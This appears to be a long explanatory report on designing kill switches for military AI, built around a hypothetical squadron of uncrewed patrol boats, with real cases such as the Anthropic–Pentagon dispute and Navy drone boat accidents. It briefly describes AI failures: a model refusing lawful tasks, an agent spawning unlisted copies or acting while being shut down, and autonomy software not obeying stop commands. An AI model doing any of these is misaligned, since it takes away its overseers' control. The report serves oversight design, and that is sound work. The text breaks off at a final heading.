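### Operator, commander or headquarters

The watch officer needs a switch because nobody else can act fast enough. In the earlier ferry example, calling the commander for permission could use up most of the 14 seconds available.

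Letting any one of several people stop the boats makes it more likely that someone will act in time. If each of two people has a 90 percent chance of noticing a problem, and their lapses are independent, at least one will notice 99 percent of the time. If the rules require both to agree before a boat stops, both must notice the problem, and the chance of that is only 81 percent. American firing ranges let anyone who sees a danger call a cease-fire, which is sensible where a needless stop wastes only a few minutes.

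At sea, an enemy who obtains a stop device could leave 20 boats adrift with their weapons locked, and a small boat without a crew is easy to steal. In August 2022, an Iranian Revolutionary Guard ship began towing an American Saildrone, a small uncrewed sailing craft, in the Gulf. The ship released it only after a US patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. If the enemy has a 1 percent chance each year of obtaining any given stop device, its chance of getting at least one in a year is about 3 percent with three devices and 22 percent with 25.

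The squadron can reduce this risk by making a boat easier to stop than to restart. One person can stop it, but clause 7 requires two people to release it. If each of the two has an independent 1 percent chance of being an impostor or acting under duress, the chance that both are compromised is one in 10,000. The stop device should also only be able to stop boats, so that a thief can't steer them with it, and the boats need a way to check that a stop signal is genuine.

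The commander needs her own switch because some decisions depend on more than what is on the watch officer's screen. If three boats have gone wrong in a week, she may want all 20 stopped before a fourth does, even though each looks fine to the watch officer. She also needs it in case the watch officer is hurt, asleep or acting in bad faith.

Headquarters is slower and knows less about any one boat, but it may be the first to learn that the same fault has appeared in two other squadrons. Normally it can phone the commander, so it needs its own switch mainly in case an enemy overruns the squadron's control post and captures every switch there. But a distant staff might misread a fight and stop the boats in the middle of it, so the rules should let headquarters use its switch only if the control post is lost or a fault appears across the fleet.

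During the testing period, someone with no stake in the result should also hold a kill switch. At American rocket ranges, a range safety officer has traditionally held the switch that destroys a rocket if it goes off course, because the launch team will be tempted to wait and hope it recovers.

### Should the vendor have a switch?

A supplier's engineers usually know a system best, and they may find a fault on one customer's boats weeks before it appears on another's. But the supplier is outside the chain of command and may have commercial or legal reasons to withdraw a product. It also doesn't have to answer for a patrol that loses its boats halfway through a mission.

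In 2022, a Ukrainian naval operation depended on the decision of one company's owner. Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol with sea drones that it controlled through SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet, but Starlink was not active around Crimea. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, later said he had refused an emergency request to turn it on because he did not want the company to be complicit in a major act of war.

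The Pentagon had a similar fear about Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic's terms allowed military uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. When Anthropic would not drop the two prohibitions, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of defence systems.

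The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes both sides' claims about control. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, wrote in a four-page memo that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behaviour during military operations. He also warned of hidden backdoors and of "drift", a decline in performance as the company introduced new data. In a later declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that officials would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits.

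Anthropic replied that it had no such switch. According to its evidence, which the government did not rebut, a model on the Pentagon's systems is static, and the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see the military's prompts. A monitoring tool on the military version scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the tool can't intervene. To change the model, the company has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. The two limits therefore existed only in the contract. The government eventually backed away from its claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

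This is a good answer to the fear of a remote off switch, but a model can also fail its users by refusing a task. Before delivering a model, developers train it to refuse some requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A refusal in the middle of an operation would be harder to fix, so a commander who relies on such a model needs to learn during the testing window which lawful orders it will refuse.

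The courts have split on whether the Pentagon could blacklist Anthropic. In her California order of 27 August, Judge Rita Lin held that the designation broke a statute aimed at adversaries who might sabotage a system. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had shown no reason to expect sabotage. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that this one rested on a different statute, which applies to "any person" who may manipulate a product's function, not only an adversary.

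The appeals court's two-judge majority reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by building restrictions into it. They accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

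The ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that had favoured the government (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

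The majority's point about motive makes sense from a commander's position, since the boats sit idle whether an agent withholds a tasking out of sabotage or conscience. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, the real-time call is a fair example. No officer should have to phone a company in the middle of an operation. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage limits.

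Anthropic also has a good argument about the limits themselves. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that they came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. A commander setting an operating envelope needs the manufacturer to warn her if its product is unreliable for a certain job, but the decision to stop or continue should stay inside the chain of command.

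The Pentagon could also have dealt with the disagreement by changing suppliers. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) points out that it could have ended the contract or limited Claude to unclassified systems. Amodei had offered to help with a handover. But the department gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests that it relied on them heavily. Such reliance gives a vendor some leverage even without a kill switch.

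The White House memorandum of June tells agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or prevent its use. Agencies must also ensure that no one can "materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

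The clause is ambiguous about whether government approval could permit a vendor to disable a system or only to modify it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* takes approval to cover both and summarises the demand as no "kill switches". On that reading, the Navy could still let a supplier hold an emergency stop. If approval covers only modification, the Navy could not do so, even during trials with the supplier's engineers on site.

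On either reading, the clause restricts companies and adversaries but does not affect the commander's own switch. It also protects her testing period, because if the supplier could change the boats' software without telling anyone, her 90 days of results would apply to a version she no longer had.

If the planning agent runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can cut it off by closing an account, even if its contract forbids this. The squadron should therefore run the agent on servers that the Navy controls, and should keep the same version for as long as the approval lasts. The supplier couldn't then withdraw a faulty model itself, so the contract should require it to report serious faults within hours, and the watch officer who receives the report needs the authority to shut the agent down.

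## How does a kill switch stop a military AI system?

When the watch officer presses the kill switch's button, a radio link carries the command to a small computer on the boat. The computer checks whether the command is genuine. If it is, the computer triggers an actuator, a part that moves something physical, such as the lever that puts the boat's gearbox into neutral. If any of these parts fails, the boat keeps going.

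### From the button to a drifting boat

The commander's 5-second limit leaves out the time the watch officer takes to notice a problem and decide to act. American test ranges count reaction time because a missile that has gone off course keeps flying towards people until something ends its flight. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) adds the safety officer's reaction time to the delays in tracking, displays and radio transmission. The squadron needs figures for both the watch officer's reaction time and the system's response time, because the supplier can answer only for what happens after someone presses the button.

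The supplier might divide the 5 seconds as follows. The times are invented, and the distances assume that the boat holds 30 knots throughout.

| Step | Time allowed | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Console registers the button and signs the command | 0.3 s | 5 m |
| Radio delivers at least one copy | 1.5 s | 23 m |
| Boat checks that the command is genuine | 0.2 s | 3 m |
| Throttle closes and gearbox goes into neutral | 2.0 s | 31 m |
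| Weapon locks and sensors confirm the safe state | 0.4 s | 6 m |
| Reserve | 0.6 s | 9 m |
| Total | 5.0 s | 77 m |

These allowances have to cover slow cases as well as typical ones, because the boat must stop in time after 99.9 percent of commands. Suppose one radio message in ten is lost. A console that repeats the command every quarter of a second can send six copies in 1.5 seconds, and the chance of losing all six is one in a million if the losses are independent. Losses at sea often aren't independent. A wave that blocks a low antenna for two seconds would stop all six copies, so the console should also send the command by satellite.

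When a copy of the stop command arrives, the boat checks its digital signature, a code that only the squadron's stop devices can produce. The boat's key can check signatures but can't make them, so an enemy who captures one boat can't use its key to stop the other 19. Each command also needs a new serial number, or someone could record a genuine stop command and play it back a week later.

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends that designers consider giving safety-related commands an expiry time. A serial number protects a stop command better, because a boat whose clock is a minute wrong might reject a genuine stop as expired.

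The department also recommends requiring at least two separate messages, in the right order, for safety-related commands. This makes sense for firing a weapon, because one stray signal can't set it off, but it makes a stop command less likely to work. If each message has a 97 percent chance of arriving, requiring both cuts the chance of a stop to about 94 percent.

Engineers usually design the last step so that the machine stops when it loses power. For instance, an electromagnet can hold a boat's fuel valve open against a spring, so that the valve closes when the current stops. A broken wire will then stop the boat unnecessarily, but if the valve needed current to close, a broken wire would disable the kill switch and nobody would know until they needed it.

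The officer then needs proof that the stop has worked. A Department of Defense precept is to treat an uncrewed system as unsafe until someone can verify a safe state. A reading from a sensor on the gearbox is much stronger proof than a message that the boat has received the command, and the console should keep showing the boat as moving until the sensor reading arrives. The department also wants operators to be able to stop a single machine if it ignores a command meant for the whole group.

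A boat keeps moving after it goes into neutral. If its speed halves every four seconds, it will coast about another 89 metres, for a total of 166 metres from the press of the button. In the earlier example, a boat turned towards a ferry 300 metres away. With a 5-second stop, coasting cuts the officer's time to notice and react from 14 seconds to less than nine.

### Cutting the power or slowing down first

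IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the moving parts and lets them run down. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. The standard doesn't cover weapons or boats, but its categories are useful for both.

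On the patrol boats, one command should stop different parts in different ways. The gun should lose power at once, as in category 0, because a weapon that can't fire is rarely a danger to bystanders. The engine needs a stop closer to category 1. The throttle has to close before the gearbox disengages, because disengaging at full throttle makes the engine race and may damage it. The first stage of any controlled stop may never finish, so a simple timer should cut the fuel if the gearbox isn't in neutral after 2 seconds.

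A controlled stop takes longer when the machine has to stow equipment first. If a drone from the delivery company DroneUp loses contact while its winch cable is out, the software waits up to 105 seconds for the winch to retract and lock. If the winch still hasn't locked, the software lets the cable unspool and sends the drone home.

An aircraft would fall if it used a category 0 stop, so it often has to circle under power, which resembles category 2. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Safety System (FSS) for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Operation* (2008) looks for alternatives to destroying drones over populated areas, including ways to recover them safely when they are out of range of local transmitters.

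Whether a state is safe depends on where the machine is and what it is doing. The Department of Defense points out that an armed weapon is unsafe in transport but acceptable while engaging a target. It also describes an uncrewed sea-craft that entered its preset safe state when its steering cable snapped, and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. The department suggests a remote shut-off switch as an alternative. A supplier could give the patrol boats several safe states for different waters, but then the software would have to choose the right one after something had already gone wrong. It is probably better for the boats always to drift after a fault, and for the squadron to keep a tow boat near any busy channel.

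### Flight termination

Flight termination systems on American test ranges must meet the strictest requirements of any kill switches in regular use. They end the flight of a missile, rocket or drone by shutting down its engine, breaking open its fuel tanks or moving its control surfaces so that it can't glide. The Range Commanders Council requires them to be at least 99.9 percent reliable at 95 percent confidence, the same figures the commander wants for her boats. On most ranges, the system may take up to a quarter of a second from command to termination. Termination must also be irrevocable, whereas two people can release one of the boats after it has been stopped.

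A single failure must not be able to disable a termination system. The standard design uses two sets of equipment, each with its own batteries, cables and connectors, placed as far apart on the vehicle as possible so that one piece of debris can't destroy both. The software must not contain undocumented features, and independent specialists must check it.

Demonstrating 99.9 percent reliability directly would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is impractical because each trial destroys a missile. The council instead treats the figure as met if the builder follows its rules for design, component tests and pre-flight checks. The 99.9 percent figure for a missile is therefore a prediction based on good engineering practice. A boat can stop and restart many times a day, so the squadron can measure much more of its own reliability figure.

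Some launches do not need safety systems this reliable. A Federal Register notice (2025) contains Federal Aviation Administration guidance on "reduced reliability" safety systems for some commercial space operations whose failures would endanger fewer people. The commander could likewise accept a lower reliability figure for an unarmed boat in an empty bay.

The council's rules for drones with an autopilot are the best model for her boats. They allow a drone to have only one independent termination path if its ordinary control link can also end the flight. The ordinary link must not be able to override the independent path or make it fail. On a patrol boat, the independent path might consist of a second radio receiver, a battery and a few relays, which would cost far less than the equipment on a missile.

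### Why the stop path should bypass the AI

The cheapest way to build a stop command is to send it to the computer that already steers the boat. The AI software receives "stop" as another instruction and closes the throttle. This will work in almost every demonstration, because the AI will be working normally.

People press the switch when the AI is not working normally. Suppose one dangerous failure in ten happens because the steering computer has frozen. If the stop command runs through that computer, it will fail in those cases, even if it passed every test on a boat that was working normally. People can then stop at most about 90 percent of dangerous failures in time. Using the earlier harm figures, the expected harm per failure is about ten times as high as with a switch that works 99.9 percent of the time.

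An AI can fail to obey a stop command even when its computer hasn't frozen. An AI that has mistaken open water for a dock may treat the command as a manoeuvre it should finish later. A language model receives the word "stop" as text along with the rest of its input, and nobody can test its response in every possible context. A relay has only two positions, so testers can check both.

The Range Commanders Council requires a termination system to work even if the vehicle's other systems fail, and recommends that its receiver send the command directly to the arming devices. The Department of Defense gives a similar example of a ground vehicle whose stability checks run on a different processor from its navigation software. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that developers who isolate critical code can also do less retesting when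 they change the rest of the software. If the supplier updates the boats' target recognition in week seven, the testers don't have to repeat every stop trial.

Combat aircraft may already be moving in this direction. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) reports that in April 2026, Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft switched between three companies' autonomy programs in mid-flight and continued its manoeuvres. This suggests that builders can remove the AI that runs a mission without removing the systems that keep the aircraft flying.

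The separation can't always be complete. A more elaborate safe state depends on more of the system that may have failed. A boat can drift with almost none of that system working, but it needs its navigation software to return to port or steer out of a shipping lane. The Department of Defense warns that a control kit retrofitted to an existing vehicle may not detect faults in the vehicle itself. If the squadron's boats are converted speedboats, the kit might report "neutral" because it moved the lever, even though the gearbox is still engaged.

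### Wave-off

Some loitering munitions, such as AeroVironment's Switchblade, have a wave-off function, which lets the operator break off an attack while the munition is diving at its target. The munition then pulls up and circles again, and the operator can send it at another target.

An operator can wave off a munition only with a live video picture, a working command link and enough room for the munition to turn away. For example, if a munition is diving at 40 metres per second and the video and command delays total one second, it travels 40 metres before it begins to respond. If it then needs 60 metres to pull out, the operator must act while it is at least 100 metres from the target, or 2.5 seconds before impact. After that, the operator cannot stop the strike, even if a child runs into view.

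A wave-off ends a munition's attack but leaves it in the air with an explosive charge and a draining battery, so it still needs a safe way to end its flight, such as destroying itself or coming down on empty ground. The patrol boats could use a similar command if the supplier arms them. "Hold fire" would lock the gun while the boat kept moving, which might be safer than leaving the boat adrift in front of an enemy. The full stop should still have its own button, so that an officer in a hurry doesn't have to pick it from a row of similar ones.

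### Stopping without a command

All the designs so far need a command to get through. With a heartbeat, the control post instead sends a short signal at regular intervals, and the machine goes into its lost-link behaviour if the signal stops. On drones made by C-Astral, the autopilot counts the seconds since the last valid message from the ground. When the count reaches a set limit, the drone tries to fly home and circle there. Users can disable this function, though the company advises against it. DroneUp's autopilot returns the drone to its launch point after five seconds without contact.

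The limit on missed signals has to balance stopping late against stopping for no reason. Suppose the squadron sends each boat a heartbeat every second and one in 20 gets lost at random. If a boat stops after three missed signals in a row, it will stop needlessly about ten times a day. With a limit of five, the whole squadron of 20 boats will have about one needless stop every two days. With a limit of ten, needless stops will almost never happen, but a boat at 30 knots will travel 154 metres before it starts to react. Real losses come in bursts, so the testers would have to measure them before choosing a limit.

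A heartbeat also can't replace the stop button. If an officer stops a boat by switching off the signal, the boat waits five seconds before responding, then takes another 2.4 seconds to act on its throttle, gearbox and gun. The total of 7.4 seconds exceeds the commander's limit.

The signal must also show that the watch officer is awake and that the link still works. If a computer at the control post sends it automatically, the boat will keep receiving it even if the officer is asleep. The Range Commanders Council warns designers to look for faults that keep a vehicle from detecting a lost link. For example, a receiver might keep passing on the last good message. Numbering the heartbeats solves this, because the boat can ignore a number it has already seen.

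A patrol may also keep radio silence on purpose, and the Department of Defense reasonably wants machines to distinguish planned losses of contact from unexpected ones. But a boat on a silent patrol can't rely on a heartbeat signal as a safeguard. It needs limits that work without radio, like the old rules that required mines to become harmless after a set time.

A time limit needs only a clock, so it works even if a boat's navigation has failed completely. If a boat travels at 30 knots and enters its safe state one hour after launch unless someone extends the patrol, it can get no more than about 56 kilometres from its starting point without an extension. An area limit can be much tighter, but it depends on working navigation. The Department of Defense also recommends an expiry time for approved targets. An officer who approves an attack on a motorboat at 10:00 has judged the scene at that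 time, and by noon a fishing boat may be alongside it.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor enforces such limits without waiting for a person. ASTM International's standard practice for aircraft, F3269, describes the usual arrangement. Complex software controls the aircraft while a simpler monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with set limits. If the aircraft is about to break a limit, a switch transfers control to a simple recovery function, which might level the wings and climb. The monitor doesn't have to identify the fault in the complex software.

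The monitor must act early. Suppose the squadron's boats must not enter the ferry lane. A boat at 30 knots may travel 8 metres past the monitor's line before a monitor that checks twice a second detects the crossing. The boat travels another 37 metres while the throttle, gearbox and gun respond, then coasts for 89. Its measured position may also be wrong by 10 metres, so the line must be about 144 metres outside the lane.

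The position of the ferry lane is easy to define, but most dangers are harder. The Department of Defense calls it a significant challenge to define a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time. It also warns that a monitor adds complexity, takes computing power and needs its own testing. A monitor can check a boat's speed with a few lines of code. To check whether a vessel is a legitimate target, it would need to recognise vessels, which would make it about as complex and fallible as the AI it supervises. A monitor can enforce simple rules for the gun, such as never firing towards the harbour, but a person still has to judge the target.

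American developers of autonomous combat aircraft already build in monitors aligned with the ASTM standard, according to the Lieber Institute. When something goes wrong, these monitors either switch the aircraft to a fallback mode or return control to a person. Returning control works better for a pilot with one drone than for an officer with 20 boats, who may be watching a different boat when one fails. So the squadron's boats should drift first and then alert the officer.

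### Stopping software agents

The Pentagon offers less detailed advice on stopping a program than on stopping a physical machine. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the department's guidance on responsible AI, calls for procedures to disengage, deactivate or roll back systems that behave in unintended ways, but sets no time limit for doing so. The 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems doesn't cover decision aids that don't act physically.

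An administrator can stop decision-support software by blocking access to it and withdrawing its recommendations from every screen, but copies may remain in briefing slides and approved plans. Staff can search for these copies if the software stamps each recommendation with a serial number and its own version number. Otherwise, they have to ask every officer who used the software that day.

An AI agent needs a stricter procedure because it can act while the administrator is working to stop it. If the squadron's planning agent starts sending boats to the wrong places, the administrator can end its process, the running copy of the program. Most operating systems have a normal way to do this, which lets a program save its work first, and a forced way, which the program can't block. These are roughly the software equivalents of categories 1 and 0. But large systems often restart a failed program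 automatically, so the administrator has to turn off the restart function too. The agent may also have started other copies that nobody has listed.

It is therefore better to start by cutting off the agent's access. If every tasking must pass through one server to reach the boats, the administrator can make that server reject everything from the agent. This stops all copies at once, including unknown ones, whether or not the model cooperates. The server should be separate from the agent for the same reason the boats' stop relay should be separate from their steering computer.

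Next, the administrator revokes the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital passes it uses to enter other systems. A system that checks only a pass's expiry time will still accept a revoked one, so an agent with a one-hour pass could keep using that system for up to an hour after the pass is revoked. The administrator can close this gap by cutting the agent's network access, including any connections that are already open. It is safe to take time over ending the agent's processes only after this is done. It may be worth freezing one copy before ending the rest, because investigators can use the agent's working memory to find out what went wrong.

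Nobody can do all this by hand in the 5 seconds the commander allows for stopping the agent. The squadron would need a script that runs the steps in order from a single command, and would have to test it as carefully as the boats' relays.

The last step is to return to an earlier version, ideally one that completed the testing window. This restores the program but not the data the faulty version changed. If the faulty agent marked a sandbank as deep water, the earlier version will still use the wrong chart. The administrator also has to restore the chart, which loses any correct entries people have made since the last good copy.

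### Recalling the boats

None of these steps stops a boat that already has its tasking. If the commander's staff need ten minutes to work out which taskings are wrong, a boat at 30 knots will travel more than 9 kilometres in that time.

She can stop all 20 boats, which also deletes their taskings. That is the right choice if she doesn't know what the agent has done, but it ends the whole patrol, including any work that people ordered. If each tasking is labeled with its author, she can instead tell the boats to cancel only the agent's orders and return to a patrol route that a person has approved.

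A recall can fail if messages arrive in the wrong sequence. Suppose the agent sends the boat an order, but a poor satellite link delays it. The recall arrives first, when the boat has no order to cancel, and the boat then obeys the old order when it arrives. The recall should therefore tell the boat to reject all orders from the agent until someone restores the agent's authority. The Department of Defense suggests a related precaution, limiting how long undelivered messages remain valid.

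The supplier could also make every tasking expire after 15 minutes unless the agent renews it. Shutting down the agent would then end its orders to every boat within 15 minutes, even one that never received the recall. But a boat at 30 knots can travel almost 14 kilometres in that time, so the commander would still need the stop button for any boat already heading somewhere dangerous.

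## When does the switch fail, or work too late?

A kill switch prevents harm only if someone notices the problem, decides in time to stop the machine and gets the command through, and the machine then stops. The chance of all this happening is a product of four probabilities:

*q* = P(someone notices) × P(they decide in time, given that they noticed) × P(the command arrives, given that they sent it) × P(the machine stops, given that the command arrived)

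This is the same *q* as in the earlier harm formula, the share of dangerous failures that someone stops in time. Suppose the four values are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.999. Their product is about 0.647, so about 35 percent of dangerous failures go unstopped, even though the mechanism on the boat fails only once in 1,000 attempts. With the earlier made-up figures, the squadron has a dangerous failure about every 30 days, so one would go unstopped about every 85 days. The expected harm per dangerous failure is about 33 times what it would be if people stopped 99.9 percent of them.

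A better mechanism hardly changes this, because the unstopped share would still be 35 percent even if the mechanism never failed. If the crew decided in time in 90 percent of cases rather than 80, the share would fall to 27 percent. For four equally reliable steps to succeed together 99.9 percent of the time, each could fail only about once in 4,000 attempts, and no watch officer is that reliable.

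A boat can meet the commander's 99.9 percent requirement at the stated jamming strength and still miss one command in ten when an enemy uses a stronger jammer.

The word "given" in the formula also matters, because the conditions that cause a failure can make it harder to stop. Suppose commands get through 99 percent of the time in clear conditions and 50 percent under jamming, and an enemy jams the boats for a tenth of their time at sea. Over all their time at sea, commands get through about 94 percent of the time. But jamming can also cause failures, for instance by cutting off a boat's satellite positioning. If half of all dangerous failures happen under jamming, the right value for the formula is about 75 percent.

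### When people trust the machine

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Tornado's identification transponder did not respond. A British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and their training had focused on generic threats rather than recognising false alarms.

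The crew could have prevented the attack by not firing, so they didn't need a kill switch. The mistake came at the first step of the chain, when they believed the classification and so saw no reason to hold fire.

On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The launchers were on standby, which in effect kept them from firing. An officer ordered them to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

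*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, classes the Patriot as a human-supervised weapon that can revert quickly to human control. This is correct about the equipment, but being able to take control quickly doesn't help a crew who don't know they need to.

People also make fatal mistakes when automation plays little part. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on it. CNAS attributes this to commanders being overloaded by simultaneous threats, and suggests that better automated processing of the data might have prevented it. The ship's sensors had shown the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. So a commander can't prevent such mistakes just by telling officers to trust the software less.

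Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer that pointed out events they needed to respond to. When the computer missed an event, its users responded correctly only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without a computer. When the computer gave wrong advice, its users followed it in about 65 percent of cases, even though other instruments contradicted it.

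Suppose the patrol boats' alarm catches 80 percent of dangerous failures, and the watch officer notices 59 percent of those it misses. Together they catch about 92 percent, which is worse than the students did on their own. The alarm would have to catch about 93 percent for the two together to match the students. The comparison is a little unfair, because the students had only a few gauges to watch and nobody could follow 20 boats that closely. The squadron still needs an alarm, but the commander shouldn't assume that her officer will stay as alert with one as without.

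An overly sensitive alarm causes a different delay. If the 20 boats produce a total of ten false alerts a day, the officer will see about 300 false alerts for every real failure. After a few weeks, most people would check the chart before pressing anything, but the officer in the earlier ferry example has less than nine seconds to respond.

Experience may not reduce automation bias quickly. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If sailors respond the same way, a crew that has used the boats for a month could be worse at catching the boats' mistakes than a crew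 that has just received them. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the result is only suggestive for trained operators.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that automation bias and short decision times lead supervisors to approve a system's decisions without checking them. It wants Congress to require that a human get at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for time-critical defences. Five seconds is better than none, but the Patriot crew had about a minute and still fired. An officer also needs independent evidence, such as a camera picture that the targeting software hasn't labelled.

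### A command that should not have arrived

A reliable link also delivers mistaken commands. On 23 June 2025, the US Navy was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the boat accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. A Navy spokesperson said the uncrewed boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

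Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), describes what appears to be the same accident. The boat was a GARC, a small reconnaissance craft made by BlackSea Technologies, and it was running autonomy software from L3Harris. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on its autonomous mode. That mode required the boat to stay 80 metres from all other objects, so it sped away from the towboat while still attached to the tow rope. The towboat's captain, who ended up in the water, had no way to take control of the drone. Another captain put his vessel between him and the advancing drone, and a third towboat pulled him out. The whole incident lasted three minutes.

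The 80-metre rule was presumably meant to prevent collisions, and on open water it would have. The boat did what its makers had programmed it to do, but in a place where nobody wanted it to do that.

The accident also exposes a gap in the commander's draft requirement, which gives no stop device to towing crews. A towboat captain towing a runaway boat would have to radio the watch officer and rely on a quick answer. The squadron could fit an isolator switch on the hull that cuts off the engine's fuel, and require the towing crew to lock it before they attach the rope. An enemy could also use the isolator at sea, but one who gets close enough to do that could probably seize the boat anyway.

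According to Isegoria, the Navy's boats got a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. Both are sensible. The squadron also requires two people to release a stopped boat, which should prevent one person's error on the dock from starting it. L3Harris said the operator who made the mistake was not its employee. That may matter for liability, but software that lets one wrong message start an engine still has a design problem.

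An accidental start could do more damage today. In July 2026 the Navy drove a GARC with an explosive warhead into a decommissioned assault ship, according to *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (The Maritime Executive, 2026).

### When stopping is the hazard

In May 2025 the Navy was launching 30 drone boats when boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The idle boats became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews worked overnight until 9 a.m. to tow them to shore. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) first reported the incident, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces the passage. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that over a dozen boats idled, so 30 was probably the number launched, not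 the number that failed.

Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that Anduril had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the software configuration. The Navy said the exercise had been safe. In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky quotes the company's reply that large integration events bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for such faults to surface. Anduril said it had fixed the fault before testing resumed, and that the reported failures were a small part of the thousands of tests it runs each year.

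Anduril is right that a test is the place to find problems like this. But the sailors were warning about what would happen if the exercise continued with the same configuration, and a good overall test record doesn't show that they were wrong.

The boats had also entered the same state our commander has chosen as safe. Twenty drifting boats are much harder to deal with than one. If the squadron has one tow boat and each recovery takes 40 minutes, recovering all 20 takes more than 13 hours. In a 2-knot current, a boat that waits two hours for its tow drifts more than 7 kilometres.

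The failure also casts doubt on the earlier estimate of a 98 percent chance of stopping all 20 boats, because boats that share software can fail together. A shared fault like the one that idled a dozen boats at once could also make that many ignore a stop command.

Two months later, a drone boat stalled unexpectedly during another Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained video of the incident. Saronic made one of the boats and BlackSea made the other. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error caused both this accident and the June capsizing, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since paused an L3Harris contract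 worth nearly $20 million, though nobody has said publicly that the accidents were the reason.

The patrol boats could easily have the same accident if an officer stops one boat in a line. If the next boat is 100 metres behind and both are doing 30 knots, the stop time and coasting distance worked out earlier mean that it will hit the first about 16 seconds after the officer presses the button, unless it turns or slows. The stop command should also go to the neighbouring boats, with an order to keep clear. If the fault is in their collision avoidance, the officer has to stop the whole line.

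### When the link breaks

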